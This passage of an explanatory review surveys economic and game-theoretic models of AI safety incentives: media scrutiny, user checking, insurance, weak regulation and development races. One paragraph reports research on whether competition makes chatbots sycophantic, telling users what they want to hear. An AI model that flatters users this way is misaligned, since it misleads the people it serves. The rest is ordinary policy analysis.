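The upper limit of 88 percent prevents the market from settling. When many users follow good media, unsafe developers lose sales and others stop copying them. As products become safer, users who trust blindly do better than those who pay for reports, so more users start to trust blindly. Once too few users follow good media, unsafe developers earn more than safe ones and spread. More users then come to harm, reports become worth buying again, and the cycle restarts.

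Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found such cycles both in their equations and in simulations of 100 users and 50 developers. Followers of good media never took over the user population. The equations have no stable state in which all users adopt and all developers are safe, unless the cost of safety is negative.

If refusers and followers of bad media stay rare, the equations imply that the safe share of developers averages 88 percent over a full cycle. At that share, users are indifferent between buying a report and trusting blindly. Raising the safety cost c from 0.1 to 0.2 would double the average share of users who follow good media, from 31 to 62.5 percent, but would not change the average safe share. Lowering the price of a report from 0.05 to 0.01 would reduce the average unsafe share from 12 to about 7 percent.

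The population may also never cycle. In two runs with c at 0.2 and users split evenly among the four policies, the population cycled when 50 percent of developers were safe at the start, but collapsed into refusal and unsafe development when 45 percent were. In both runs, only 25 percent of users followed good media at first, short of the 62.5 percent needed, so unsafe development initially spread. The outcome depends on whether good media gain enough followers before safe developers become so rare that users give up on AI products.

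Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran the equations from 1,172,286 starting states, with both the price of a report and the safety cost at 0.1, and the population collapsed in 38.6 percent of them. The calculation gives every starting state equal weight, so this figure is not the probability that a real market would fail. The population collapsed mainly when most users refused and most developers were unsafe at the start, so a new industry with a bad reputation would be more likely to collapse than one that users already trust.

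The finite populations recovered from collapse because some actors kept trying other strategies. Even when every user began by refusing to adopt and every developer by building unsafely, the simulated populations consistently reached high levels of cooperation. Real markets also have some room for experiment, and a few users who try a reviewer's recommendations could be enough to restart adoption.

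### Free-riding on scrutiny

The cycles arise because scrutiny benefits people who do not pay for it. When every developer is safe, a user who follows good media gets a payoff of 0.31, while one who trusts blindly gets 0.40. The follower spends 0.05 on the report and loses another 0.04 on average by heeding false warnings. Developers are safe because of these followers, but one user among thousands cannot change what developers do by cancelling a subscription, so each has a reason to cancel. Users therefore face a social dilemma similar to the one developers face over the cost of safety.

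Free reports would reduce the problem without removing it. If a government or charity paid the whole cost, users would follow good media until about 95 percent of developers were safe, and then stop because of the false warnings. If the free reports were 99 percent accurate, users would follow them until 99.5 percent of developers were safe. Public money may therefore do more good if it also pays for better investigations than if it only makes existing ones cheaper.

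In practice, many people learn about scandals for free, as they did with the pizza glue. This helps users but moves the free-riding problem to the media. Rival outlets and social media accounts can repeat a finding without paying for the investigation, which makes it harder for the original outlet to recover its costs.

### Why commentators investigate

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues fix the quality of the two kinds of media in advance. Balabanova and colleagues instead let journalists and other opinion leaders, whom they call commentators, decide whether to investigate. Commentators form a fourth population alongside users, developers and regulators. They investigate developers in one version of the model and regulators in another.

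A commentator whose recommendation is right gains reputation worth G, and one whose recommendation is wrong loses H, provided that somebody follows the recommendation. Investigating costs E and always gives the right answer. A lazy commentator saves E but is wrong with probability w. If x is the share of users who follow commentators, the two kinds earn on average

investigating commentator: xG − E

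lazy commentator: x[(1 − w)G − wH]

Investigation therefore pays when

x × w × (G + H) > E

Investigating is worthwhile for commentators only if the audience, the chance of being wrong and the damage from a mistake are all large enough. Balabanova and colleagues set w at one half. If all users follow commentators and an investigation costs 0.5, G and H together must exceed 1. If it costs 5, which they consider less realistic, G and H together must exceed 10. In their simulations at this higher cost, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased when commentators had little reputation at stake. When commentators had more at stake, accurate reporting recovered and developers had less opportunity to neglect safety.

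Suppose that all commentators investigate developers and all users follow the commentators. Users then know which products are safe, so developers build safely whenever b is larger than c, as in the basic game with informed users. Regulators, however, gain nothing from paying the cost K of effective regulation. Users adopt every safe product whether or not regulators are effective, so lax regulators receive the same funding as effective ones. Users adopt no unsafe products, so regulators have no offenders to penalise and earn no rewards for catching them. In the resulting stable state, commentators investigate, users follow them, developers build safely and regulators are lax.

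If commentators investigate regulators instead, users adopt a product only when its regulator is effective. A lax regulator loses its funding, as under the conditional trust described earlier, but developers now have to fear the regulator instead of the press. If all users follow commentators, the two versions lead to good outcomes under the following conditions.

| | Media investigate developers | Media investigate regulators |
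|---|---|---|
| Commentators investigate when | w(G + H) > E | w(G + H) > E |
| Developers build safely when | b > c | F > c |
| Regulators | Lax | Effective when funding A exceeds cost K |

Investigating developers is simpler than investigating regulators because it requires neither an adequate penalty F nor enough funding for regulators. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that media can act as soft regulation where effective regulators do not exist. However, the comparison assumes that both investigations cost the same. A journalist may find it easier to establish whether an agency carries out inspections than whether a complex AI system is safe, and one report on an agency can inform users about every product it oversees.

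Balabanova and colleagues published the paper in a Royal Society journal in April 2026. The text of its 2025 preprint contradicts the preprint's tables on two points. According to the text, a state with unsafe developers and effective regulators is stable when media investigate developers. The table of eigenvalues, whose signs show whether small disturbances grow or die out, implies that this state is unstable and that the one with safe developers and lax regulators is stable. One passage also describes w as the chance of being right, while the payoffs treat it as the chance of being wrong. The second error does not affect the simulations, because they set w to one half, which makes the two chances equal.

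The good outcome is stable here, unlike in the model of Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, partly because users have fewer options. They can either follow commentators for free or refuse every product. They cannot ignore the commentators and adopt everything, so investigations cannot lose their audience to blind trust.

### Commentators who always say "safe"

A lazy commentator who tosses a coin to judge products is wrong half the time, however many of them are safe. A commentator could also avoid investigating by calling every product safe, and would then be wrong only about the unsafe ones. Balabanova and colleagues do not examine this case, so what follows is an inference from their payoffs.

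If y is the share of developers who are safe, such a commentator is wrong with probability 1 − y. Substituting this for w gives a new condition for investigation:

x(1 − y)(G + H) > E

When every developer is safe, the left side is zero and investigation is never worthwhile, no matter how much reputation is at stake. The state that was stable when lazy commentators guessed at random is now unstable, because a commentator who praises everything is always right and avoids the investigation cost E. With a gain of 5 for being right, a loss of 1 for being wrong and an investigation cost of 0.5, an investigator does clearly better than a commentator who guesses, but does better than one who always says "safe" only while more than one developer in twelve is unsafe.

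Commentators would then cycle as users do, investigating when scandals are common and repeating press releases when they are rare. If only 1 percent of developers were unsafe, the reputation at stake would have to be a hundred times the cost of an investigation to make investigating worthwhile. Paying a newsroom to test products regardless of what it finds would avoid this problem, because its income would not depend on finding unsafe products.

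The same change affects the model of Correia da Fonseca and colleagues. A user who follows a free outlet that praises every product adopts every product and gets the same payoff as a user who trusts blindly, while believing that someone has checked. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues recognise that real outlets may be biased for or against AI and propose adding bias to the model. They also cite research that links overly optimistic coverage with greater adoption of unsafe products. Users in the model follow only one source at a time, so it does not cover what people do when an enthusiastic outlet and a critical one disagree.

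### Users who check for themselves

People who use the same AI system every day can also judge it from their own experience. Bashir and colleagues model a user and a developer who interact repeatedly, ten times in most calculations. They define trust as checking less often, so someone who uses a chatbot daily but verifies every answer has adopted it without trusting it. Checking could mean verifying an output or looking up how an auditor rated the system, and each check takes time or money.

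Users choose among five policies. The table shows each policy's average payoff per meeting when a safe product adds 4 to the user's payoff, an unsafe one subtracts 0.8, and each check subtracts 0.5.

| User's policy | Developer is safe | Developer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | 4 | −0.8 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt at first, check every time, and adopt again only if the developer was safe | 3.5 | −0.58 |
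| The same, but check only a quarter of the time after three safe results in a row | 3.76 | −0.58 |
| The same, but check only a quarter of the time after three unsafe results in a row | 3.5 | −0.32 |

A user who checks adopts an unsafe product only once in ten meetings. With an adoption gain of 4, a safety cost of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1, a safe developer earns 3.5 per meeting from any user who adopts. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 from a user who trusts blindly but an average of only 0.39 from one who checks. If nobody refuses outright, safe developers earn more once about 11 percent of users check, even though the penalty is far smaller than the cost of safety.

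Keeping those users is again the difficulty. When all developers are safe, users who trust blindly do better than users who check, because they avoid the effort of checking. Bashir and colleagues show that if checking takes any effort, a state with only safe developers and only users who check is not stable. They identify three simple long-run outcomes that can be stable.

| Long-run outcome | When it is stable |
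|---|---|
| Users refuse, and developers are unsafe | Unsafe products harm their users |
| Users adopt without checking, and developers are unsafe | Unsafe products still have some value, and F is smaller than c |
| Users adopt without checking, and developers are safe | F is larger than c |

The last outcome is the only good one, and it depends on the penalty. As in the basic game, if users adopt a product regardless, its developer stays safe only when the penalty F is larger than c. With a smaller penalty, unsafe development spreads, and users who trust blindly cannot notice or punish it. Even with a large enough penalty, a market that starts with users refusing products and developers being unsafe can stay that way if unsafe products are harmful.

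Bashir and colleagues then simulated a penalty of only 0.1 and a safety cost of 0.5, so most of the incentive for developers to invest in safety had to come from users.

- When checking cost little, all developers became safe. The most common users were those who check less often after repeated unsafe results.
- At a checking cost of 0.5, users alternated between blind trust and vigilance, and developers between safe and unsafe development.
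- At a checking cost of 1, a quarter of the value of a safe product, most users first trusted blindly. Developers exploited them, users abandoned the product, and the market stayed unsafe.

The good result when checking takes little effort may be less secure than it looks. Users who trust blindly still do slightly better than users who check, so they should gain ground, only more slowly. Easier checking delays the loss of safety, but preventing it permanently would require either checks that take no effort or a penalty larger than c.

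In populations of 100 users and 100 developers, where unsafe products were harmful, the size of the penalty mattered less when the cost of checking was low. At a cost of 0.1, users who always checked coexisted with users who adjusted how often they checked, whatever the penalty. At costs of 0.5 and 1, these policies lost their advantage, and users mostly refused the product if the penalty was weak or adopted it without checking if it was strong.

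Users who copy successful users stop checking sooner, because they can see that those who trust blindly are doing well. Bashir and colleagues therefore tested artificial agents that learn by trial and error from their own experience (reinforcement learning). With the same penalty of 0.1, safe development now survived a checking cost of 1, weakened at 1.5 and collapsed at 2. When agents tried a random policy 10 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, 56 percent of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. Some users who keep checking out of habit or curiosity may therefore protect the rest. Faster learning made development less safe, because users discovered sooner that they could do without checking.

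Bashir and colleagues therefore recommend making checking easier through standard documentation, accessible audits, published results of attempts to break a system, and independent evaluations, and backing these measures with credible penalties. However, their model penalizes unsafe developers automatically, without a regulator who might cut corners. Users in the model also learn that a developer is unsafe only after adopting its product, which is too late if the first failure is irreversible.

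### Harm to people who are not users

In all three models, users punish developers only for harm that the users themselves would suffer. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues list harms that this leaves out, including copyright violations by language models, biased decisions against minority groups, and political polarisation caused by recommendation algorithms. Better information would not solve this problem, because a selfish user who knows that a product harms only strangers still gains by adopting it.

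In the first media model, users have less reason to check developers when most of the harm falls on bystanders. Suppose an unsafe product does 0.8 of harm, 0.1 to the user and 0.7 to bystanders. If reports are priced at 0.05 and are 90 percent accurate, users buy them only when between 16 and 31 percent of developers are safe, compared with 30 to 88 percent when users bear all the harm. Above 31 percent, users do better by trusting developers without checking. If all the harm fell on bystanders, users would never buy a report. Regulators could also fail to protect bystanders, because in the model of Balabanova and colleagues they have no incentive to work when media expose every product that harms users.

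Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was an extreme case in early 2026. Over 24 hours, its account on the social network X posted about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, according to a researcher's count in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The images gave the users who requested them what they wanted and harmed the people pictured, who had not consented. Media worldwide covered the scandal, but Grok's share of the US chatbot market rose from 14 percent in December to 17.8 percent in January, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026).

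An analyst quoted by Reuters attributed the growth mainly to promotion on X, so these figures are not evidence that the scandal attracted users. However, any users who left in protest were too few to outweigh the other causes of growth. Downloads of the separate Grok app later fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April. Social Media Today connects this decline with X's decision to restrict some of Grok's functions to paying users, so it is not clear evidence of a delayed boycott. Publicity did have an effect, since X introduced curbs amid public outrage and official investigations. But the curbs were incomplete, and Reuters found in February that the chatbot itself still produced such images when asked.

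Some users care about harm to others, and the model can include their concern. If users in the example above counted the bystanders' loss of 0.7 at half its value, they would buy reports until about 80 percent of developers were safe, instead of 31 percent. The practical difficulty is that this concern must last and be strong enough to change what people use.

A dispute over military AI offers some evidence on both points. In late February 2026, the developer Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that the number of Americans uninstalling OpenAI's ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent in a day, and one-star reviews by 775 percent. Claude became the most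 downloaded app in the United States. These users were not simply protecting themselves from a faulty product, although some may have feared that the surveillance would include them.

The reaction was much smaller when measured by use. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13 percent on the Saturday after the announcement, but Lee puts the decline from the previous week at only 2 percent. OpenAI still responded. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement and said it would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. A protest can therefore influence a developer even if few users leave. This protest was also an imprecise punishment, because the Pentagon had already agreed to limits for OpenAI similar to those Anthropic had demanded,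 according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

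## Customers and business partners who pay for safety

Users in the models so far can only adopt or refuse a product, but real customers can also pay more for one they consider safer. In the basic game, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product, so a user who could recognise one would pay up to 0.4 extra for it, four times the cost c of developing it safely. If the premium exceeded c, developers would build safe products without any threat of a penalty. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) suggest that companies with stronger commitments to their users' rights and welfare may gain an advantage with safety-conscious consumers, businesses and regulators.

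Like scrutiny by users, this pressure applies mainly to harm that customers suffer themselves. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls failures that cause such harm product accidents. One example is a chatbot giving its user bad advice.

Safety against product accidents is hard to separate from product quality. Language models sometimes present invented claims as fact, and Trout argues that solving this problem would give a firm a substantial advantage, because unreliability keeps AI out of high-stakes work such as core financial operations. Competition should therefore push developers to fix frequent failures that annoy customers. Precautions against a rare catastrophe bring no comparable advantage, and a startup that must show rapid revenue growth may not be able to wait for the benefit.

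Customers also have to recognise a safe product. Consumers can consult published error rates and reviews, but a business that uses AI throughout its operations may struggle to foresee the consequences. Some AI vendors now promise to cover certain losses, and insurers such as Munich Re and the startup Armilla AI sell policies for small and medium-sized product accidents. An insurer's judgment of a product is credible because the insurer loses money if the product fails. Trout works for another startup in this market, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

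### What buyers and investors reward

The clearest figures on what buyers will pay concern privacy. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each respondent was shown six pairs of hypothetical subscription plans and chose one plan or neither from each pair. The plans differed in price and three other features, and Zou calculated how much each feature was worth per month to people who would choose a plan.

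| Feature | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No human reviews the conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24. These sums are large for a consumer subscription, but they come from hypothetical purchases. More than 80 percent of respondents worried about how developers used their conversations, yet only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60 percent did not know whether their assistant was trained on their conversations, and people who did know took more steps to protect themselves. Zou's plans did not differ in how often the assistant made dangerous mistakes, so the experiment does not show what people would pay to avoid them.

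Trust does not lead directly to market share either. Among respondents who ranked both, 59 percent trusted Anthropic's Claude more than ChatGPT, but only 7 percent of all users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58 percent for ChatGPT. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that people with greater trust in AI were more likely to say they would pay a monthly fee for AI agents (odds ratio 1.52), but among those willing to pay, trust did not significantly predict the amount. Ash, Capozza and Galletta's *Demand for Conversational AI*, a preregistered choice experiment with 1,989 Americans, found that privacy affected demand but the mode of interaction did not.

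Customers may also want a product that is bad for them. For example, competition may make chatbots more sycophantic, meaning that they tell users what they want to hear. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants who did not know which model they had used preferred newer models to older ones, but did not prefer a more sycophantic version. This suggests that competition may not push developers to make chatbots more sycophantic. But we would expect the same result if developers had already made their models as flattering as users like, which may be more than is good for users.

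Share prices offer indirect evidence of what accidents cost. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' market value. Accuracy failures reduced it most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This order is consistent with investors penalizing defective products more than harm to outsiders. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average loss, 21 percent after adjusting for market movements, but covers only five American firms.

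Investors also seem to consider accidents that have not happened yet. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) compared American companies by their environmental, social and governance ratings. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, shares in the worst-rated fifth lost 2.9 percent relative to what their usual behaviour predicted, while shares in the best-rated fifth gained 1 percent. The difference was greater among companies more exposed to AI, and ratings for privacy and data security were most strongly associated with returns.

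That study excludes technology companies, so it covers firms that use AI rather than firms that develop it. It also does not show that customers left. Analysts did not change their earnings forecasts differently for the two groups, and Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors wanted a higher return for holding riskier shares. In 2023 and 2024, AI-exposed companies with poor ratings outperformed those with good ones. This is consistent with investors being rewarded for bearing risk, but a manager looking at those two years would have seen little penalty for neglecting that risk.

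Companies also focus more on some harms than on others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risks that the companies involved had disclosed in filings to American investors. The filings covered half of the matched incidents, and covered system failures far more often than harm to society. The results suggest that companies disclose a kind of harm only when someone can hold them accountable for it.

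### A provider and the firms that build on its model

Many people use AI through a firm that has built a service on another developer's model. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so it has a reason to pay for a safer model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a sequence of moves by one provider of a language model and several competing firms that use it.

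1. The provider decides how much to invest in making its model safer.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety work to add for its own service.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Safety work here means collecting data and training the model on it. Let n be the amount of data the provider uses and k the amount a firm adds. In a simple case of Tsoy's formula, the firm's cost per unit of output is

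a + h / (k + √n)

Here h measures how expensive accidents are, and a covers all other costs. The square root is there because the provider's general data is less relevant to a travel agency than the agency's own. If a unit of the firm's data costs λ, and S is the profit the firm loses for each unit by which its costs rise, the firm adds data until

k + √n = √(hS/λ)

If the provider has already reached this level, the firm adds nothing. (Tsoy writes h and S as b and A.)

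Competition makes S larger than it would be if the firms maximized their joint profit. A firm that reduces its accident costs can produce more cheaply and take customers from its rivals. The firm gains from this, but its rivals' losses largely offset that gain for the industry as a whole. With five firms whose products are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), Tsoy's formulas make S about 3.7 times as large as it would be if the firms maximized joint profit, and the level of safety about 1.9 times as high.

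In this example, safety is also about 9 percent higher than the level that maximises the sum of profits and customers' benefits from the products. That sum leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers, so the extra safety is not necessarily wasteful. More competitors can mean less safety. Going from two firms to five lowers the level by about 20 percent, because each firm sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents.

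The provider pays for its safety work before it negotiates with a firm, and it cannot recover the money by refusing a deal. The two then divide the gain from using the model according to their bargaining power, so the provider bears the whole cost of its safety work but receives only part of the benefit. If it receives half and firms pay by subscription, it uses only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise joint profit, as long as the firms still add some safety data of their own. If the five firms above instead pay for each unit of text processed, it uses only about an eighth, because such fees discourage firms from using the model and leave less profit to share.

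The firms would collectively gain by paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates alone. Their customers may still get an equally safe service, since each firm makes up the difference with its own data. But this wastes money, because five travel agencies, for example, pay separately for work the provider could have done once. The final service is less safe only when the provider does so much of the safety work that the firms add nothing, which can happen when it serves many firms. Even then, the provider may invest enough, because fierce competition between the firms raises what they will pay for a safer model.

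All this depends on accidents costing the firms money, through lost reputation or official penalties. Tsoy also restricts the model to minor failures that become rarer as training data grows, and excludes catastrophic risks.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety never reduces total safety work, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms, though a very strict minimum may lead firms to stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that weak rules can reduce safety.

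Laufer and colleagues model a general developer, who builds a system for many purposes, and a specialist, who adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. The general developer moves first, and they compare its work to a base camp from which the specialist climbs further. Both developers can improve the system's safety and performance, and they share the revenue.

In the simplest example, each side receives half a unit of revenue for every unit of final safety and pays the square of its own contribution. With no rule, each contributes 0.25, so final safety is 0.5 and each gets a payoff of 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875 from safety. The table shows what happens when the law sets a minimum for the specialist's finished product but none for the general developer.

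| Legal minimum | General developer contributes | Specialist contributes | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A minimum of 0.4 lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4. The specialist will bring the product up to the minimum even if the general developer contributes nothing, so the general developer can stop contributing and still earn 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is more than the 0.1875 it earns by contributing. The specialist's payoff from safety falls to 0.04, but it stays in business because the product's performance also earns money. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety to that minimum. Below 0.375, the general developer earns more by continuing to contribute.

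The general developer cannot exploit a rule this way if the rule applies only to it. If the general developer has to reach 0.4 before handing over the system, the specialist still finds it worthwhile to add 0.25, and final safety rises to 0.65. The same minimum reduces safety when it applies to the specialist instead.

Rules for both sides can work even better. If the general developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, each side contributes 0.5, final safety doubles, and each side's payoff from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both sides would have liked to promise these contributions without a rule, but each would then have gained by contributing less than it promised. The result depends on where the minimums are set. A minimum of 0.1 for the general developer and 0.4 for the finished product still leaves safety at 0.4.

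Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs rise with the square of effort, as they do here, and both sides would invest in safety and performance without a rule, then some weak rule backfires. They also simulated 49,686 games to see whether letting the two sides negotiate their shares of revenue would solve the problem. Under each of the three negotiation methods they tried, some rules still backfired.

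Tsoy says the two models disagree because Laufer and colleagues simplify costs and leave out competition between specialists and bargaining over fees. The costs matter because they determine how a specialist responds when the general developer does less. In Tsoy's model, each specialist aims for a fixed level of safety and replaces whatever the general developer leaves out, so a weak minimum gives the general developer no new opportunity to save money. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, the specialist adds the same 0.25 however little the general developer has done, unless the law requires the specialist to do more. Tsoy's assumption seems reasonable where improving safety means buying more data at a steady price, and Laufer and colleagues' assumption seems reasonable where each improvement is harder than the last. A regulator who does not know which applies would be safer including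 the general developer in the rule.

### Safety research that rivals can copy

Tsoy's firms compete on safety because each keeps the benefit of its own data. But when a developer publishes a better way to control AI systems, its rivals may be using it within months. Suppose a research project costs 10 and would save each of five developers 4 in accident costs. The five would save 20 in total, but a developer that paid for the project alone would lose 6. It would not win customers either, because its rivals would be just as safe.

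Trout argues that AI safety research is especially prone to this problem because it mainly produces ideas and algorithms, which spread more easily than machinery, and because a developer has to pay for it before earning anything from the result. The problem is smaller for gradual improvements to existing training methods, because these also improve current products. It is more serious for exploratory work, such as controlling systems that nobody can trust or designing systems that engineers could mathematically prove safe.

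In a survey that Trout cites, 70 percent of machine learning researchers thought that safety research deserved more priority. When the examples of such research included biased decisions by AI, fewer said it deserved "much more", which Trout takes to mean that the field neglects catastrophic risks in particular. The survey records opinions about priorities, so it cannot show how much of the shortfall is due to copying. The standard remedy is public funding, which Trout still considers essential.

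### The case for and against compulsory insurance

Trout also proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes. A company cannot lose more than it owns. If a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $100 million. An insurer that set premiums according to risk would charge the developer now for part of the damage it might cause, and the developer could lower its premiums by taking more care.

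Insurance can also make people careless because someone else pays for the damage, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices outweigh this effect. In the evidence Trout collects, insurance appears to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but it sometimes made small, frequent pollution worse.

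Much therefore depends on the design of the requirement, and Trout contrasts two versions.

| | Weak requirement | Strong requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and firms that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| What the policy covers | Many harms, most of them small | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Insuring through one's own subsidiary | Allowed | Forbidden |

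Under the weak version, Trout expects insurers to compete for customers, exclude catastrophes where they can, and learn about the risks from claims as they come in. The largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would do little to restrain them. Under the strong version, an insurer would have to study the risks before its first claim.

Insurers may refuse to sell such policies. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that cover of a few hundred million dollars would cost 6 to 10 percent of the insured sum each year, and that the market would probably fail beyond $500 million. A $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year at the 10 percent rate. Trout proposes that governments encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide cover jointly if no mutual is formed.

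A mutual could also address the problem of copied research, because its members would share the cost of safety research as well as the benefit. The developer in the earlier example would then pay 2 for a project that saved it 4. Some insurers already do similar work. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its prices according to what the inspectors find.

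Critics doubt that insurers can judge AI developers as well as they judge power plants. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose argument Trout discusses, point out that insurers struggle to tell which companies have good cybersecurity. If an insurer cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, it has to charge both the same, so the careful one gets no discount. Trout replies that insurers can still require particular precautions, as cyber insurers do when they require more than a password to log in. They can also charge more for larger operations, which would at least discourage developers from releasing risky products too widely.

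A single insurer for the whole industry might also have an incentive to keep safety standards low. Where courts hold a developer liable only if it fell below the industry's usual standards, lower standards can save the insurer money. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the damage it causes even if it took the usual precautions.

Requiring $2 billion of cover would also do little to make developers bear the full cost of a catastrophe. A disaster could cost $100 billion, and the richest developers could pay $2 billion themselves. The case for the requirement depends more on inspections and shared research. Insurance covers accidents for which a developer is liable, so it also would not deter deliberate misuse or harm for which nobody can sue.

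Trout acknowledges that relying on private insurers could stop governments from building their own expertise. It could also help governments regulate, since insurers sometimes test a precaution and then ask for a law requiring everyone to adopt it, as they did with the airbag.

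## Rivalry between developers and the case for one rule that binds all

Penalties, informed users, paying customers and insurers all affect what a developer gains or loses from its own product. Several researchers argue that the temptation to neglect safety comes instead from the race to build the most powerful AI first. A developer in this race falls behind whenever it stops to check its work, and a fine or a boycott may matter little compared with winning. On this view, the remedy is a limit on the speed of development that binds every developer, because none can slow down alone without losing ground to the others.

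### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

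Suppose there are n teams, none knows any team's skill, including its own, and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s, so the team gains sε/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the change adds ε to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/n.

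When μ, which measures how much skill counts, is 1, two competing teams each choose a safety level of 1/2. With five teams, each chooses 1/5, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. A team in a crowded field seldom wins, so its precautions seldom affect the outcome. Teams take more care when they mind less about a rival winning or when skill counts for more. If μ is 2, for example, two teams take every precaution.

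Knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. If the two teams with μ = 1 can see each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. The inspections that solve an assurance game show whether a rival is being careful, not how skilled it is. An auditor who published capability scores alongside safety results might therefore undo some of the inspections' benefit.

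More teams usually increase the danger in this model. But when each team knows only its own skill, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. If skill matters enough, extra teams then make a disaster less likely.

How far away the prize is also matters. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of the race used in the argument about over-regulation. The race lasts a set number of rounds. Developers share a small market in each round, and the first to finish the race takes a large prize. Some developers are conditionally safe, so they begin safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

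In a race of 100 rounds, the prize outweighs everything else. An unsafe developer takes the lead in the first round, and a conditionally safe rival cannot catch up by then abandoning safety. When unsafe development was 1.5 times as fast and carried a 75 percent risk of disaster, unsafe developers made up 81 percent of the population in the long run. At the same risk, their share was 20 percent or less in a race of a million rounds, where the prize is too remote to matter. A conditionally safe developer in this longer race loses only one round to an unsafe rival, so reciprocity can protect it even when outside monitoring is weak.

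Without monitoring, the payoffs that Han and colleagues use favour conditional safety over unsafe development once the risk of disaster exceeds 78 percent in a short race or 25 percent in a long one. The 25 percent figure is too low because the formula omits the risk that a conditionally safe developer runs while retaliating, and including it raises the threshold to 50 percent. More competitors make safety harder to achieve in a short race. With five developers instead of two, copying leads to safety only when the risk of disaster exceeds 94 percent.

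Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine what happens when more firms divide an industry's fixed total resources. Each firm splits its resources between speed and safety in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. With more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

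Dziuda, of the University of Chicago, explains in an article by its public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. This could also explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while spending billions on the race, since a common rule would relieve the pressure to keep up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also describes firms rushing to deploy at an expected loss, but proposes private liability as a deterrent, which would work without any limit on speed.

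The critical number of firms also matters for proposals to restrict computing power. More resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner, but they make it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with few firms.

### How speed creates risk in Gan's model

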